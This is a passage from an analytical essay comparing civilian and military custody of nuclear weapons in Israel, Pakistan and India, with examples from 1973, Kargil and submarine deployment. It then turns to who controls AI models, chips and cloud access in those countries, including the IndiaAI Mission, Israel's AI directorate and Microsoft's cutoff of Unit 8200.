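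Raz argues that if Quandt is right about the dates, either Azaryahu was wrong about the meeting or Dayan went behind Meir's back. A third possibility is that missile crews ran the kind of check Peres described, Quandt saw a report of it, and Meir still refused the much larger step Dayan wanted. This fits most of the testimony, but it does not explain why nobody else in Washington remembered the report.

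The summary of *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair* calls the chance of manipulating the arsenal without approval from the top "minimal". That is plausible for the pits, but less so for the air force's missiles. By Ne'eman's account, the head of the army, not Meir or Dayan, ordered a nuclear hint sent to Egypt by way of Moscow. He needed no nuclear parts to do this, so civilian custody of the pits let civilians block a nuclear explosion but not a nuclear threat.

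### The wars with Iran

Israel's wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026 have revealed almost nothing about custody in crises. No participant is known to have described who had custody of the weapons during either war, or whether anyone proposed to ready them. This silence is weak evidence that nothing changed, since Ya'akov talked to Cohen 32 years after the events he described, and Israel later arrested him for talking. The wars also tested the system less severely than the 1973 war did. Iran could hit Israeli cities with missiles, but it has no border with Israel and could not overrun the country with tanks.

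The only relevant change known to outsiders came earlier. Cohen reports that Israel built a command centre beneath the government buildings in Jerusalem to prepare for a possible war against Iran. The security cabinet first met there in May 2018. Cohen assumes that the centre is one of the main hubs of nuclear command. It should make decapitation harder and help the prime minister stay in touch with whoever has the weapons, but its existence does not reveal who that is.

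### Pakistan, 1999: Kargil and the coup

Israel's prime minister heard about the proposed nuclear preparations in 1973 from her defence minister, whereas Pakistan's prime minister may have heard about his country's preparations in 1999 from the president of the United States.

In the spring of 1999, Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side. India fought to take them back. On 4 July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington to ask President Bill Clinton for help in ending the fighting. Bruce Riedel, the White House aide who took notes, wrote in a 2002 account of the meeting that American intelligence had seen signs that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear arsenal for possible deployment. Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew that his army was preparing nuclear missiles. Sharif seemed taken aback,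 and said only that India was probably doing the same. Later in the meeting he denied having ordered the preparations.

Many writers have concluded that Sharif did not know. Riedel's account is also consistent with a prime minister who knew something and was surprised that the Americans did too. Sharif had good reason to deny responsibility to a president whose help he needed. If the account is accurate, it does show that Sharif did not claim to be in control of the missiles.

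General Pervez Musharraf, the army chief who had planned the Kargil operation, rejected the story in his 2006 memoirs. He wrote that Pakistan's nuclear capability was not yet operational in 1999, and that exploding a device is far from being able to deliver one. The second point is fair, but according to Khan, Pakistan had by 1998 produced warheads and acquired both aircraft and ballistic missiles to carry them. The army could therefore have moved missiles out of their garrisons whether or not it was ready to fire them with nuclear warheads, and American intelligence could have mistaken the movement for nuclear readiness. Quandt's inference about the Jerichos had the same weakness. The American intelligence on Kargil is not public, so outsiders cannot use it to decide between an aide's notes and Musharraf's denial.

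India may have readied weapons as well. The Indian journalist Raj Chengappa reported in 2000 that India had prepared some bombs so that crews could quickly fit them to aircraft or missiles. If so, the scientists who kept the parts must have helped.

The second test came on 12 October. Sharif dismissed Musharraf, who was on a flight home from Sri Lanka, and named the head of the intelligence service in his place. Senior officers refused to accept the change. Soldiers surrounded the prime minister's house and seized the state television station, and by that night Musharraf controlled the country.

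For a few hours during the coup, two generals each had a claim to lead the army, and so to direct the nuclear programme. Sharif was still the lawful prime minister. But Pakistan had no law on nuclear command, and the officers of the Strategic Plans Division (SPD) belonged to the armed forces that were overthrowing him. There is no public evidence that anyone moved a warhead or that the SPD's officers hesitated over whom to obey. Unlike the coup of 1977, this one did not change custody, because the army already had the weapons.

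No faction tried to use the arsenal against another, which was reassuring, but the quiet also showed how little Sharif controlled. Unlike Meir, who had a civilian in the corridor who would take her instructions, Sharif had no such official, and the army chief he tried and failed to dismiss also ran the nuclear programme.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 7 May 2025 India attacked targets in Pakistan, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Early on 10 May Indian missiles struck several Pakistani air bases, one of them in Rawalpindi, where the army has its headquarters. Pakistan's military then told reporters that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. A few hours later the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said on television that no meeting had taken place and none was scheduled. A ceasefire followed that afternoon.

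Merely calling such a meeting sends a signal because, according to Khan, one of the authority's committees directly controls the deployment of strategic forces in a war. As a member of the authority, Asif was in a position to know whether it had met, but he also had a reason to calm things down once the warning had been heard.

If he told the truth, the military used the name of a body chaired by the prime minister to alarm India and the United States, and the body never met. Sharif may have approved or even suggested the announcement, but nobody has shown whether he did or was bypassed. Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then chairman of Pakistan's joint chiefs, said at the end of May that neither side had moved towards using nuclear weapons. The 27th Amendment abolished his post six months later.

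Even less is known about India. Prime Minister Narendra Modi met his senior ministers, the national security adviser and the service chiefs before the attack, and let the armed forces choose the targets and timing of conventional strikes. There is no public report that the Political Council met during the fighting, but the same ministers could have discussed nuclear weapons in the Cabinet Committee on Security. General Anil Chauhan, then Chief of Defence Staff, said afterwards that there was a lot of room between conventional operations and the nuclear threshold. He did not say whether anyone had moved a warhead or a pit.

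### Who controlled the decision

| Episode | Who had custody | Who acted | The head of government's part | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, May–June 1967 | Probably civilians | Three officers planned a demonstration | Unknown, though Eshkol may have rejected the idea | Ya'akov, partly contradicted by Tzur |
| Israel, 7 October 1973 | Civilians had the pits | Dayan asked to prepare a demonstration | Meir refused | Azaryahu at second hand, with some support from Bar-Lev |
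| Israel, 17 October 1973 | Air force had the missiles | Elazar put a battery on show | Apparently did not give the order | Ne'eman |
| Pakistan, Kargil, 1999 | Army | Army reportedly readied missiles | Sharif denied ordering it | Riedel, contradicted by Musharraf |
| Pakistan, 10 May 2025 | Army-run SPD | Military announced a nuclear meeting | Unclear | Conflicting official statements |

Civilian custody and civilian control of the decision clearly went together only once, on 7 October 1973. Even then, Dayan, who pressed for preparations, was a civilian minister, although he had once been chief of staff. Some of the soldiers were more cautious. According to an account that Colby and colleagues cite, Elazar and the other generals in the army's command bunker that day rejected a proposal to use nuclear weapons against the Syrians, made by General Ze'evi, who had edited the Shimshon order.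 Dayan was stopped because he needed Meir's consent and two other ministers were in the room to argue against him. If Meir had agreed with him, keeping the pits away from the army would not have stopped him.

The episodes partly support both views. Danger from abroad explains why people turned to nuclear weapons when they did. Ya'akov acted when many Israelis feared for the country's survival, and Dayan when he thought the army was collapsing. Domestic arrangements better explain what happened next. Meir could stop the preparations because the custodian worked for her, whereas Sharif, when Clinton questioned him, could only say that he had given no order.

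But the danger in 1973 never became as great as Dayan feared. Galili and Allon argued partly from principle, but they also told Meir that the reserves would arrive in time, and they were right. If the Syrians had broken through on the Golan Heights that night, Dayan could have repeated his request with a much stronger case. The rules would still have required Meir's agreement, and she might have given it.

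## Whether separation survives weapons kept ready to fire

Civilian custody in India and Israel has depended on keeping the parts of a weapon away from each other and from the launcher. Golda Meir could stop nuclear preparations in 1973 by speaking to one civilian, because his staff kept the pits. If Israel's weapons had been complete missiles aboard a submarine in the Mediterranean, the captain would have had custody and the civilian would have had nothing to withhold. Separation is difficult when missiles are carried on submarines or sealed in tubes. India now has submarines built to carry nuclear missiles, Israel may have armed its submarines with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan is developing a nuclear missile for submarines. India is also sealing some of its land-based missiles in tubes.

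### Tubes and submarines

A missile canister is a tube that protects a missile from the weather while a truck carries it. Crews launch the missile directly from the tube. In *Indian nuclear forces*, which describes the arsenal of January 2021, Kristensen and Korda write that missiles in canisters already have their warheads fitted so that crews can launch them quickly. South Asian Voices estimates that canisters cut the launch time from hours to minutes.

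On land, civilians could keep custody of a missile even if it is sealed in a canister with its warhead attached. They could hold the whole canister in a guarded store and release it to an army truck in a crisis. The pit and the trigger would no longer be held by separate agencies, but soldiers would still not have the weapon until civilians released it. However, the missile can launch within minutes only if the canister is already on the truck, so a government that locked its canisters away would lose most of the speed they offer.

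A submarine leaves much less room for compromise, because its warheads have to travel with the crew. It is useful because it can hide while an enemy destroys bases and cities on land, and then retaliate. If its warheads were ashore, it couldn't retaliate after a surprise attack without returning to port to collect them, which would expose it just when the enemy was looking for it.

### What India has built

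The table groups Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 by whether the weapon needs a sealed tube.

| Indian weapons | Estimated warheads | Sealed in a tube? |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs for aircraft | 48 | No |
| Prithvi-II and Agni-I to Agni-IV missiles | 80 | No |
| Agni-V missiles | 24 | Yes |
| K-15 submarine missiles | 12 | Yes |
| In store, probably for more Agni-Vs and for new missiles such as the Agni-P and K-4 | 26 | Yes, once the missiles are in service |

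About two-thirds of India's warheads thus belong to weapons that crews can arm shortly before use. The other third belong to sealed missiles or seem to be set aside for future ones, and this is the part of the arsenal that is growing.

India's navy commissioned its first ballistic missile submarine, the Arihant, in 2016 and its second, the Arighaat, in August 2024. The third, the Aridhaman, entered service on 3 April 2026. The government has not announced this, but the Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026) reports that defence officials confirmed it to Indian journalists and the defence minister hinted at it on social media the same day. A fourth should follow in 2027. In StratNews Global's *India's Deployment Of A Nuclear Deterrent At Sea Catches The World's Attention*, retired Indian submarine officer Anil Jai Singh says that with three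 boats India can keep one on patrol at all times.

The missiles are less advanced than the boats. The K-15 has a range of only 700 kilometres, so the Arihant would have to sail close to an enemy's coast to use it. The K-4 should reach 3,500 kilometres. India has test-fired it twice from the Arighaat, most recently in December 2025, but Kristensen and Korda think it needs more tests before it is ready.

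### Are there warheads at sea?

In November 2018 India's government announced that the Arihant had completed its first "deterrence patrol". Kristensen and Korda doubted that its missiles carried nuclear warheads. In September 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) thought India was taking steps towards "pre-mating" some of its warheads, which means fitting them to missiles in peacetime. In June 2026 SIPRI for the first time counted some Indian warheads as deployed. It estimated that India may have put about twelve on one submarine that makes occasional patrols, and warned of "considerable uncertainty".

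Kristensen and Korda worked on all three findings, so the findings are not independent. In the latest one, they infer from the patrols and from India's use of canisters that warheads are aboard. They cite no official or witness who says so. They have more evidence for their similar estimate for China, because American officials told them privately that a Chinese submarine on patrol may carry warheads. The figure of twelve warheads is the number of K-15s that fit in the Arihant. The two analysts had already assigned that boat twelve warheads in January 2021, and have since changed only where they think those warheads are.

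India's World, an Indian magazine, points out that the whole claim rests on one carefully worded sentence. Others were soon less careful. Zahir Kazmi, an adviser at Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division (SPD), wrote within hours that SIPRI had vindicated his warnings about India. He has an obvious interest in saying so. CAPSS (2026), an Indian military think tank, objected that journalists often confuse a submarine's normal operation with a high state of alert. India's government has not confirmed the claim.

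The inference is still reasonable. India would hardly build a fleet large enough for continuous patrols if it meant to leave the warheads ashore, though a navy may send out a missile submarine without warheads for some years to train its crews. India has probably begun to mate warheads to missiles at sea or will do so once the K-4 is ready. The evidence is weaker for land-based missiles. SIPRI counts every Agni-V warhead as in storage, so even these analysts do not say India keeps its land-based missiles armed in peacetime.

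India may also have shortened its preparations without any new technology. In 2013 Narang reported that former security officials and former officers of the Strategic Forces Command (SFC) said some weapons meant for retaliation against Pakistan could be released "within seconds or minutes". India then had no canister missile in service and no commissioned missile submarine. If these sources were right, some warheads were already very close to their aircraft or missiles. That is hard to reconcile with Admiral Prakash's account a year later, in which many politicians thought a delay of hours or days did not matter.

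### Codes instead of distance

Arceneaux expects India's politicians to keep tight control even over sealed missiles. Three former insiders told him in early 2019 that technical controls and procedures would be enough to maintain control at sea. Balraj Nagal, a retired general who commanded the SFC from 2008 to 2010, called the new missiles a "natural evolution" that simply improved the arsenal. Arvind Gupta, the former deputy national security adviser, said that strict civilian oversight remained a "guiding principle". Prakash also expected control to hold, and his view is more credible because he has criticised so much else about the system.

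But these were mostly predictions. Prakash left the navy in 2006 and Nagal left the SFC in 2010, years before the Arihant entered service. Only Gupta was in office at that point, and all three spoke well before SIPRI thought any warheads had gone to sea.

On a submarine, the crew would have complete missiles, while officials ashore would keep the code and send it with the order to fire. The prime minister would no longer depend on convoys to bring the parts together after an attack, and a captain who wanted to start a war on his own would not have the code.

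How well this works depends partly on the lock, which a skilled person might get round given enough time. A submarine's crew may be out of reach for weeks, whereas troops can surround a base on land within hours. But each warhead is inside a missile in a launch tube, and sailors presumably lack the training to tamper with it. India has not said how its locks work, so outsiders cannot judge how long they would hold.

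The larger problem is getting the code to the submarine. If an enemy destroyed New Delhi and the navy's transmitters, a crew without the code could not retaliate, and retaliation is the submarine's main purpose. India could keep the code in a safe aboard, but then the lock would protect the weapons from thieves without stopping the captain from using them without authorization.

South Asian Voices argues that a submarine with mated warheads must have some authority or physical ability to launch after an enemy strikes first. It also argues that India may keep political control through coded locks. Both can be true only if the prime minister or a designated successor survives the attack and still has a radio link to send the code. India's codes can replace separation only to the extent that those conditions hold.

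In *Unpacking India's Evolving Nuclear Strategy Amidst Regional Threats*, Chopra, a retired air marshal, writes that the older system already had authorisation codes at each stage. He considers that system secure but too slow, and thinks its slowness is why India came to need mated weapons. If he is right about the codes, India already had them as well as separation, so at sea it is giving up separation rather than exchanging it for codes.

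Arceneaux names Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang as holding the opposing view. In *India's Counterforce Temptations* (winter 2018–19), they argue that Indian officials have become more interested in destroying Pakistan's nuclear weapons before Pakistan can fire them, and that India is acquiring the accurate, quick-firing missiles and the surveillance that such a strike would require. If India hoped to strike first, it could not assemble its weapons slowly, because Pakistan would see the preparations and move or fire its missiles.

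Clary and Narang's argument is about strategy more than custody, and India still promises not to use nuclear weapons first. But their argument gives a reason to doubt that mating will stop with a few submarines. Nagal's "natural evolution" would end once India had a force that could survive an attack, whereas an India interested in striking first would also have reason to keep missiles on land ready to fire. If India began to mate its Agni-Vs in peacetime, that would support Clary and Narang, because India does not need them that ready just to retaliate.

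### One order by two routes

Suppose India had needed to retaliate in about 2010, when separate agencies still kept the parts of its weapons. The prime minister and the Political Council decide to use a weapon, and the national security adviser passes on the order. Staff of the Department of Atomic Energy take a pit from its vault, staff of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) bring the trigger and detonators, and the two groups assemble the weapon. With the approval of the prime minister's office, the custodians move the weapon to a safer place. After a further approval, they and an SFC crew fit it to a missile. The prime minister's office then releases the missile to the military, and the crew receives a code and fires.

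Now suppose the weapon is a K-15 aboard the Arihant. Before the boat sails, somebody has to approve loading complete missiles, and the scientists have to hand over the warheads. Both steps happen in port and in peacetime, perhaps weeks before any crisis. The order to fire goes from the prime minister through the national security adviser to the SFC and then to the boat. StratNews Global reports that the submarines come under the SFC, not the navy, although naval crews sail them. India has published no account of the steps aboard, such as how many officers must agree, so the second column below is partly inference.

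| Who could block the order | Parts in three places | Missile on a submarine at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Yes, at any of four stages | Yes, by not giving the order |
| National security adviser | Yes | Yes |
| Department of Atomic Energy | Yes, by keeping the pit | No |
| DRDO | Yes, by keeping the trigger | No |
| Commander of the SFC | Yes | Yes |
| Whoever keeps the code | Yes | Yes, if the code is ashore |
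| Crew | Yes, by refusing to fire | Yes, by refusing to fire |

The two civilian agencies lose their power to block the order when the submarine leaves port. The prime minister keeps the final decision but can no longer prepare a weapon in stages and stop partway. An enemy now has to find the submarine or cut its communications, instead of destroying a vault, a laboratory or a road between them.

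The difference is greatest when a crew tries to fire without an order. In 2010 a missile crew that tried this would have had a missile without a warhead, while a submarine crew would have everything it needs except, probably, the code.

India could put a civilian scientist aboard with a key or part of the code, which would give a civilian agency some power to block a launch, but there is no public evidence that it does this. The scientist would also be one civilian among a naval crew, far from anyone who could support a refusal.

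### Israel's Dolphins

In the early 1990s, Israel decided to build submarines that could carry nuclear weapons. According to Cohen, it had been alarmed by its failure to detect Iraq's nuclear programme and by Iran's renewed interest in nuclear power. Some in the army resisted the idea for years, until Germany offered to pay much of the cost of the first three boats. Israel now has five diesel-electric Dolphin-class submarines. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the submarines could carry up to twenty nuclear cruise missiles in total and that Israel has about ten warheads for them.

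In 2019 Cohen asked whether Israel's submarines have nuclear weapons aboard, whether those weapons are assembled, and whether sailors or civilians look after them, but he had no answers. Kristensen and Korda assume that Israel still stores all its warheads apart from its launchers.

If the submarines normally sail without warheads, civilians still have custody and Israel still follows the storage rule that grew out of its promise to the United States. This is less risky for Israel than for India, because none of Israel's enemies has nuclear weapons that could destroy its arsenal without warning. Israel could load the submarines when danger grew, but they would have to be in port, and loading them would take hours that the government might not have.

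Israel could also keep the weapons aboard in pieces. The Dolphins would probably fire their cruise missiles through torpedo tubes, and crews store such weapons on racks inside the hull, within reach. A civilian technician might keep the pits in a locked container and fit them only on the prime minister's order. India could not easily do this with ballistic missiles in vertical tubes. Israel's sixth submarine, the Drakon, may not allow it either, because it appears to have vertical tubes. Outsiders do not know which missiles will go in them or whether any will be nuclear.

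The last possibility is that sailors have complete weapons secured by coded locks. Civilian custody would then have ended for those weapons, though not necessarily for the bombs and missiles on land. Such an arrangement would also be hard to reconcile with the old argument that Israel has no finished nuclear weapons. Nobody has produced evidence of this, but because of Israel's secrecy, evidence might not appear for decades.

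### Pakistan's army and its own units

In Pakistan, where civilians do not have custody of the nuclear weapons, new weapons can still weaken the army leadership's control over its own units.

The Nasr missile is the clearest example of how readying weapons to fire weakens this separation. Kristensen and Korda count 24 launchers, with one warhead for each, and give the missile a range of 70 kilometres, so a battery has to be close to the fighting to be useful. In peacetime the SPD stores the warheads, as it does the rest of Pakistan's arsenal. Once they go to the front, officers of an ordinary army formation have custody, and the SPD must rely on codes and on radio links that an Indian attack might cut.

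The codes may not be a reliable barrier at that point. Khalid Kidwai, the former head of the SPD, has said they have twelve characters, which makes guessing hopeless. But Arceneaux thinks the units probably have technical teams who can bypass the locks.

Longer-range missiles are easier to keep under central control. The Shaheen-II, for example, can reach targets 2,000 kilometres away, so the SPD can keep the missile's launchers and warheads far behind the front until late in a war. The 24 Nasr warheads are only about a seventh of the arsenal, but the SPD would have to release them first.

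Pakistan's sea-based missile, the Babur-3, has a range of 450 kilometres and is not yet in service. Kristensen and Korda expect it to enter service in about 2027. According to South Asian Voices, Pakistan commissioned the first of eight new Hangor-class submarines on 30 April. StratNews Global cites a report that Pakistan asked China in 2024 for the means to launch nuclear weapons from submarines, and offered a permanent base at the port of Gwadar in return. China reportedly found the request unreasonable.

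If Pakistan sends nuclear missiles to sea, the army will have to trust another service with them. The constitution now reserves the nuclear command for an army general, yet a naval officer would have the warheads for weeks at a time. That gives the army a reason to keep the Babur-3's warheads ashore until a crisis, or to put SPD officers aboard. Either would let the army keep more control, though the first would leave Pakistan without a weapon that could survive a surprise attack.

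South Asian Voices warns that Pakistan may respond to greater readiness in India and China by giving its units the ability to fire in peacetime. As far as anyone can tell, Pakistan has not done this.

### Technology and choice

China is a one-party state and India is a democracy, and both kept warheads away from missiles for decades. Kristensen and Korda now think both may have placed a few warheads with operational forces, perhaps 34 of China's 620 and 12 of India's 190. Britain, also a democracy, has given its submarine crews complete weapons since the late 1960s. Regime type therefore does not predict which countries give their navies custody of warheads. A better predictor is whether a country wants a nuclear force that can survive at sea, because no government has found a way to keep such a force on patrol while civilians ashore keep the warheads.

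But India's government chose to build submarines largely because China and Pakistan could attack its weapons on land. This is better evidence that outside threats affect custody than anything in the three countries' earlier history. The threat affected custody indirectly, by leading politicians to want a weapon whose pits the scientists could not keep.

Politicians still decide how far the change goes. They can choose how many submarines sail with warheads, who keeps the codes, and whether missile canisters on land stay in storage or go on trucks. Israel has had Dolphin submarines for more than 25 years, and there is no evidence that its civilians have given up custody of the pits. Most of India's warheads are for aircraft and older missiles, which do not need to be armed in peacetime.

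The balance of power between civilians and soldiers also affects whether a government can reverse the change. An Indian submarine has to return to port after each patrol, and a prime minister who regretted the arrangement could then order the crew to hand the warheads back to the scientists. The navy would almost certainly obey, but a Pakistani prime minister could not expect the SPD to obey a similar order.

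## Who controls advanced AI in the three countries now

An Indian submarine crew may have complete missiles that it cannot fire without a code sent from shore. Many governments are in a similar position with AI, because a foreign company runs the model they use and can cut off their access. India, Israel and Pakistan have not built models that match the best American ones, so any account of who controls AI in each country has to cover suppliers as well as ministries and armies.

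### Weights, chips and the power to cut off

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers can run the model. The largest Indian model described below has 106 billion weights, which take up roughly 200 gigabytes in a common format and would fit on a portable drive.

The computers are harder to get. Large models run on specialised processors called GPUs, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Training a model can take thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, but running it takes far fewer.

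Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patients' records. It could get one in several ways, and each gives outsiders a different amount of power over it.

| How the hospital gets the model | Who has the weights | Who has the computers | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays an AI company for access over the internet | The company | The company or its cloud supplier | The company, at once |
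| Downloads a free model and runs it on rented servers | The hospital | The cloud supplier | The supplier, until the hospital moves its copy elsewhere |
| Downloads a free model and runs it on its own machines | The hospital | The hospital | No outside supplier |

Governments can also act through the companies they regulate. The United States licenses exports of advanced chips, and in October 2023 it extended the licence requirement to Pakistan, among other countries. In January 2025 it announced caps on sales to many more countries, including India and Israel, but withdrew them that May before they took effect. Export rules limit how many more chips a country can buy, but it can still use the ones it has, so the rules matter most to a government that wants to train larger models.

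### India: public money and private machines

India's main programme, the IndiaAI Mission, belongs to the civilian ministry for electronics and information technology. The government has given it more than 100 billion rupees, or over $1 billion. Private cloud companies hold most of the computers. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports that 14 suppliers have signed up to provide more than 38,000 GPUs from data centres in six cities.

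That figure may be higher than the number of GPUs running. In June 2025, when the mission had approved 34,333 GPUs, the suppliers had installed about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

The mission also chose twelve teams to build Indian models. One of them, the start-up Sarvam AI, trained its models on 4,096 Nvidia GPUs that another Indian company, Yotta, provided under the mission. Business Today's *The Sarvam moment* (2026) reports that only 30 to 40 people at Sarvam work on the models. The mission gave 9.89 billion rupees to BharatGen, a group of universities and institutes that includes several Indian Institutes of Technology.

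*From Proposals to Products*, by the Indian research institute IMPRI, lists the models that the teams had launched by February 2026. The largest, Sarvam 105B, works in 22 Indian languages and is rated as competitive with GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025. Sarvam 105B may well be better for Indian users who do not speak English. In general ability, though, it is roughly equal to the OpenAI model, which Indians could already download, and the best American models are now far ahead of both.

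Yotta could have stopped Sarvam from training the model by turning off the machines, and the government could have made the training much more expensive by ending the subsidy. But Sarvam has published the finished model's weights, so anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them, whatever Sarvam, Yotta or the government later decides.

The Indian government may also gain influence as a part-owner of start-ups. PIB, the government's press office, says the mission covers up to a quarter of a start-up's computing costs through a mix of grants and equity. A shareholder can press a company to change its plans, but that gives slower and weaker control than having the only copy of the weights.

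India depends on other countries mainly for chips. NVIDIA says it is working with Yotta and two other Indian companies, L&T and E2E Networks, to supply the mission. The chips are in India and Indian companies operate them, so the United States could delay the next generation of Indian models more easily than it could disable the present one. Indians who use American chatbots are easier to cut off, because the American companies keep the weights.

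In 2019 the defence ministry set up its own Defence AI Council and Defence AI Project Agency. The defence minister chairs the council, whose members include the service chiefs, and the agency reports to the civil servant responsible for defence production. The DRDO, which kept the triggers of India's bombs, has had an AI laboratory in Bengaluru since the 1980s. The government describes the mission's shared GPUs as a service for start-ups and universities, so the armed forces' most sensitive work presumably runs on other computers, which the mission's figures do not identify.

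In both nuclear weapons and AI, Indian civilians control the budget and scientists do most of the early work. But the service chiefs have sat on the defence ministry's AI council from the start, whereas the armed forces had no part in the nuclear weapons programme for decades. India also has nothing in AI like the separate storage of nuclear pits and triggers. Sarvam, Yotta and the IT ministry each supplied something that Sarvam's model needed, but none of them needed the others' consent to run it once it was built.

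### Israel: a small directorate and a well-equipped army

Israel's government approved a National AI Directorate in September 2025 and put it in Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office. Its head is Erez Askal, a retired brigadier general who commanded Unit 9900, which analyses satellite images and maps for military intelligence. The prime minister's office appointed him without a public competition, according to CTech's *Netanyahu’s office takes direct control of Israel’s AI policy*. *Israel’s New AI Directorate Is an Opening for the U.S* (2026), published by the Washington think tank FDD, reports that the cabinet approved a national programme on 16 June 2026 and that Askal presented his priorities at Israel's embassy in Washington.

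The directorate is prominent in government but has few computers. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* puts its staff at 20 in August 2026 and its budget for the year at 3 billion shekels, roughly a billion dollars. The country's only civilian supercomputer belongs to the Innovation Authority and has about 4,000 processors leased from Nebius, an Amsterdam cloud company. The directorate wants 100,000 new Nvidia processors, which would cost about $13.5 billion. Officials were reportedly willing to settle for 3,000 to 6,000 for government and universities and to encourage private companies to buy the rest.

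The government was also planning to put the new supercomputer abroad, where it could build faster. Critics objected that Israel would then depend on the host country for an important government resource. A host government could seize the machines or cut their power, even if Israelis owned every processor.

Askal has warned about this kind of dependence. At a conference on 9 November 2026, he said that whoever controls AI "will control the switch of states" (i24NEWS, *Israel’s AI chief*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns* reports that he expects AI to run electricity, water and health care before long. He said that if foreign companies supply it, countries without a plan could lose much of their sovereignty within five to seven years. He has an interest in giving this warning, because he runs the agency that would receive the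 money for an Israeli alternative.

His directorate has asked for proposals for an Israeli language model, partly in case American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic deny Israelis access to their models. In August the directorate still did not know who would build it. Globes reported that Anthropic was about to buy Decart, one of Israel's most promising AI companies.

Israel's defence establishment is further along. The defence ministry created an AI and Autonomy Administration on 1 January 2025 to lead research for all the military branches. The ministry's *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration* (2025) credits the idea to Eyal Zamir, a retired general who was then the ministry's director-general and has since returned to active duty as the army's chief of staff.

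The army trains its own language models. In December 2025 it moved this work into a new AI Division, partly to train all its models in one place and keep the data secure. Globes' *IDF restructures tech divisions* reports that the army feeds the models data on combat, logistics and personnel, and that it has three times as many GPUs as just before the war that began in October 2023. Soldiers use the models for tasks such as summarising radio conversations and reconstructing an incident within minutes. In September 2026 Zamir announced a separate branch for unmanned systems and AI, which was expected to open by early December, according to CTech's *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare*.

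The army therefore has both the weights and the computers for the models it trains on its own machines. This is close to the reverse of Israel's nuclear arrangement. By Cohen's account, a civilian agency under the prime minister kept the pits, and the army did not. Askal's directorate is also under the prime minister, but there is no sign that it has a copy of the army's models or that the army needs its permission to use them. The defence minister still has authority over the army.

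The two sides also overlap in personnel. Several of the directorate's first employees came from the defence ministry, and a former officer leads it. The directorate resembles the Directorate for Special Means, the joint nuclear office of the ministry and the army, in this respect.

### What Microsoft could and could not switch off

Israel's army runs some of its systems on outside suppliers' computers, and one of those suppliers, Microsoft, withdrew in 2025. Unit 8200, the army's electronic eavesdropping unit, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, since 2022. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites intelligence sources who said the unit did not have enough storage of its own for an entire population's calls. By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's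 servers in the Netherlands.

The Guardian and the Israeli magazine +972 revealed the project in August. Microsoft's terms forbid customers to use its services for mass surveillance of civilians, so the company hired a law firm to investigate. The investigators examined Microsoft's business records but did not open the customer's files. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the records supported parts of the Guardian's story and that the company had disabled some of the defence ministry's subscriptions, including storage and AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

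Unit 8200 had about seven weeks' warning before Microsoft ended its access. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* summarises the Guardian's report that the unit seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Israeli military officials told reporters that they had backed up the data and that the army's operations had not suffered. They would probably have said this even if it were false, but the early move makes it plausible that the unit kept the recordings.

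A customer can copy its recordings to another company's servers, but it cannot take along an AI model it uses over the internet, because it never has the weights. Microsoft has not named the AI services it disabled, so outsiders cannot tell whether the unit lost anything it could not replace.

Microsoft also left most of the relationship in place. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms the findings but adds that the company still provides the defence ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation.

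European Union law may also have influenced the decision. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the British research institute IHRB, argues that Microsoft was alarmed because the servers were in Europe, which exposed the company to EU law. If so, the servers' location gave European regulators some influence over an Israeli intelligence unit without their having to issue an order.

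Israel had tried to prevent such a cut-off in its contract with Google and Amazon, which supply most of its government's cloud services under a project called Nimbus. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which carries a +972 investigation based on leaked documents, reports that the contract forbids the two companies to impose sanctions like Microsoft's, even if their policies change. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Guardian, adds that the contract bars them from suspending access even if Israel breaks their terms of use. Google and Amazon have denied evading their legal obligations.

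The companies could still cut Israel off, although such a contract forbids it. Israel could sue for damages afterwards, but that would be little help to an army that had lost a service during a war. The Nimbus servers are in Israel, so the government could perhaps seize them, though running them without the companies' engineers and software would be difficult. A contract with Israel also might not protect the companies if the United States ordered them to stop serving Israel.

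Berger expects security agencies to rely less on foreign companies if those companies often withdraw, and Israel has begun to do this on a small scale. The army's AI Division uses open-source software so that it can change suppliers. In August 2026 the defence ministry ordered a "sovereign AI platform" from a local company for 14.9 million shekels, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jeen Defense wins 14.9m NIS defense AI contract*. But the AI Division is also moving more work from Microsoft to Google and Amazon, which are also American.

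Less dependence on companies also has a drawback, because an army with its own models and computers does not have to persuade any of them. Berger argues that companies may be among the few outsiders able to refuse an intelligence agency, since courts tend to defer to governments on national security. He also concedes that nobody has settled how a company should decide which programmes to stop.

### Pakistan: a civilian policy and an air force centre

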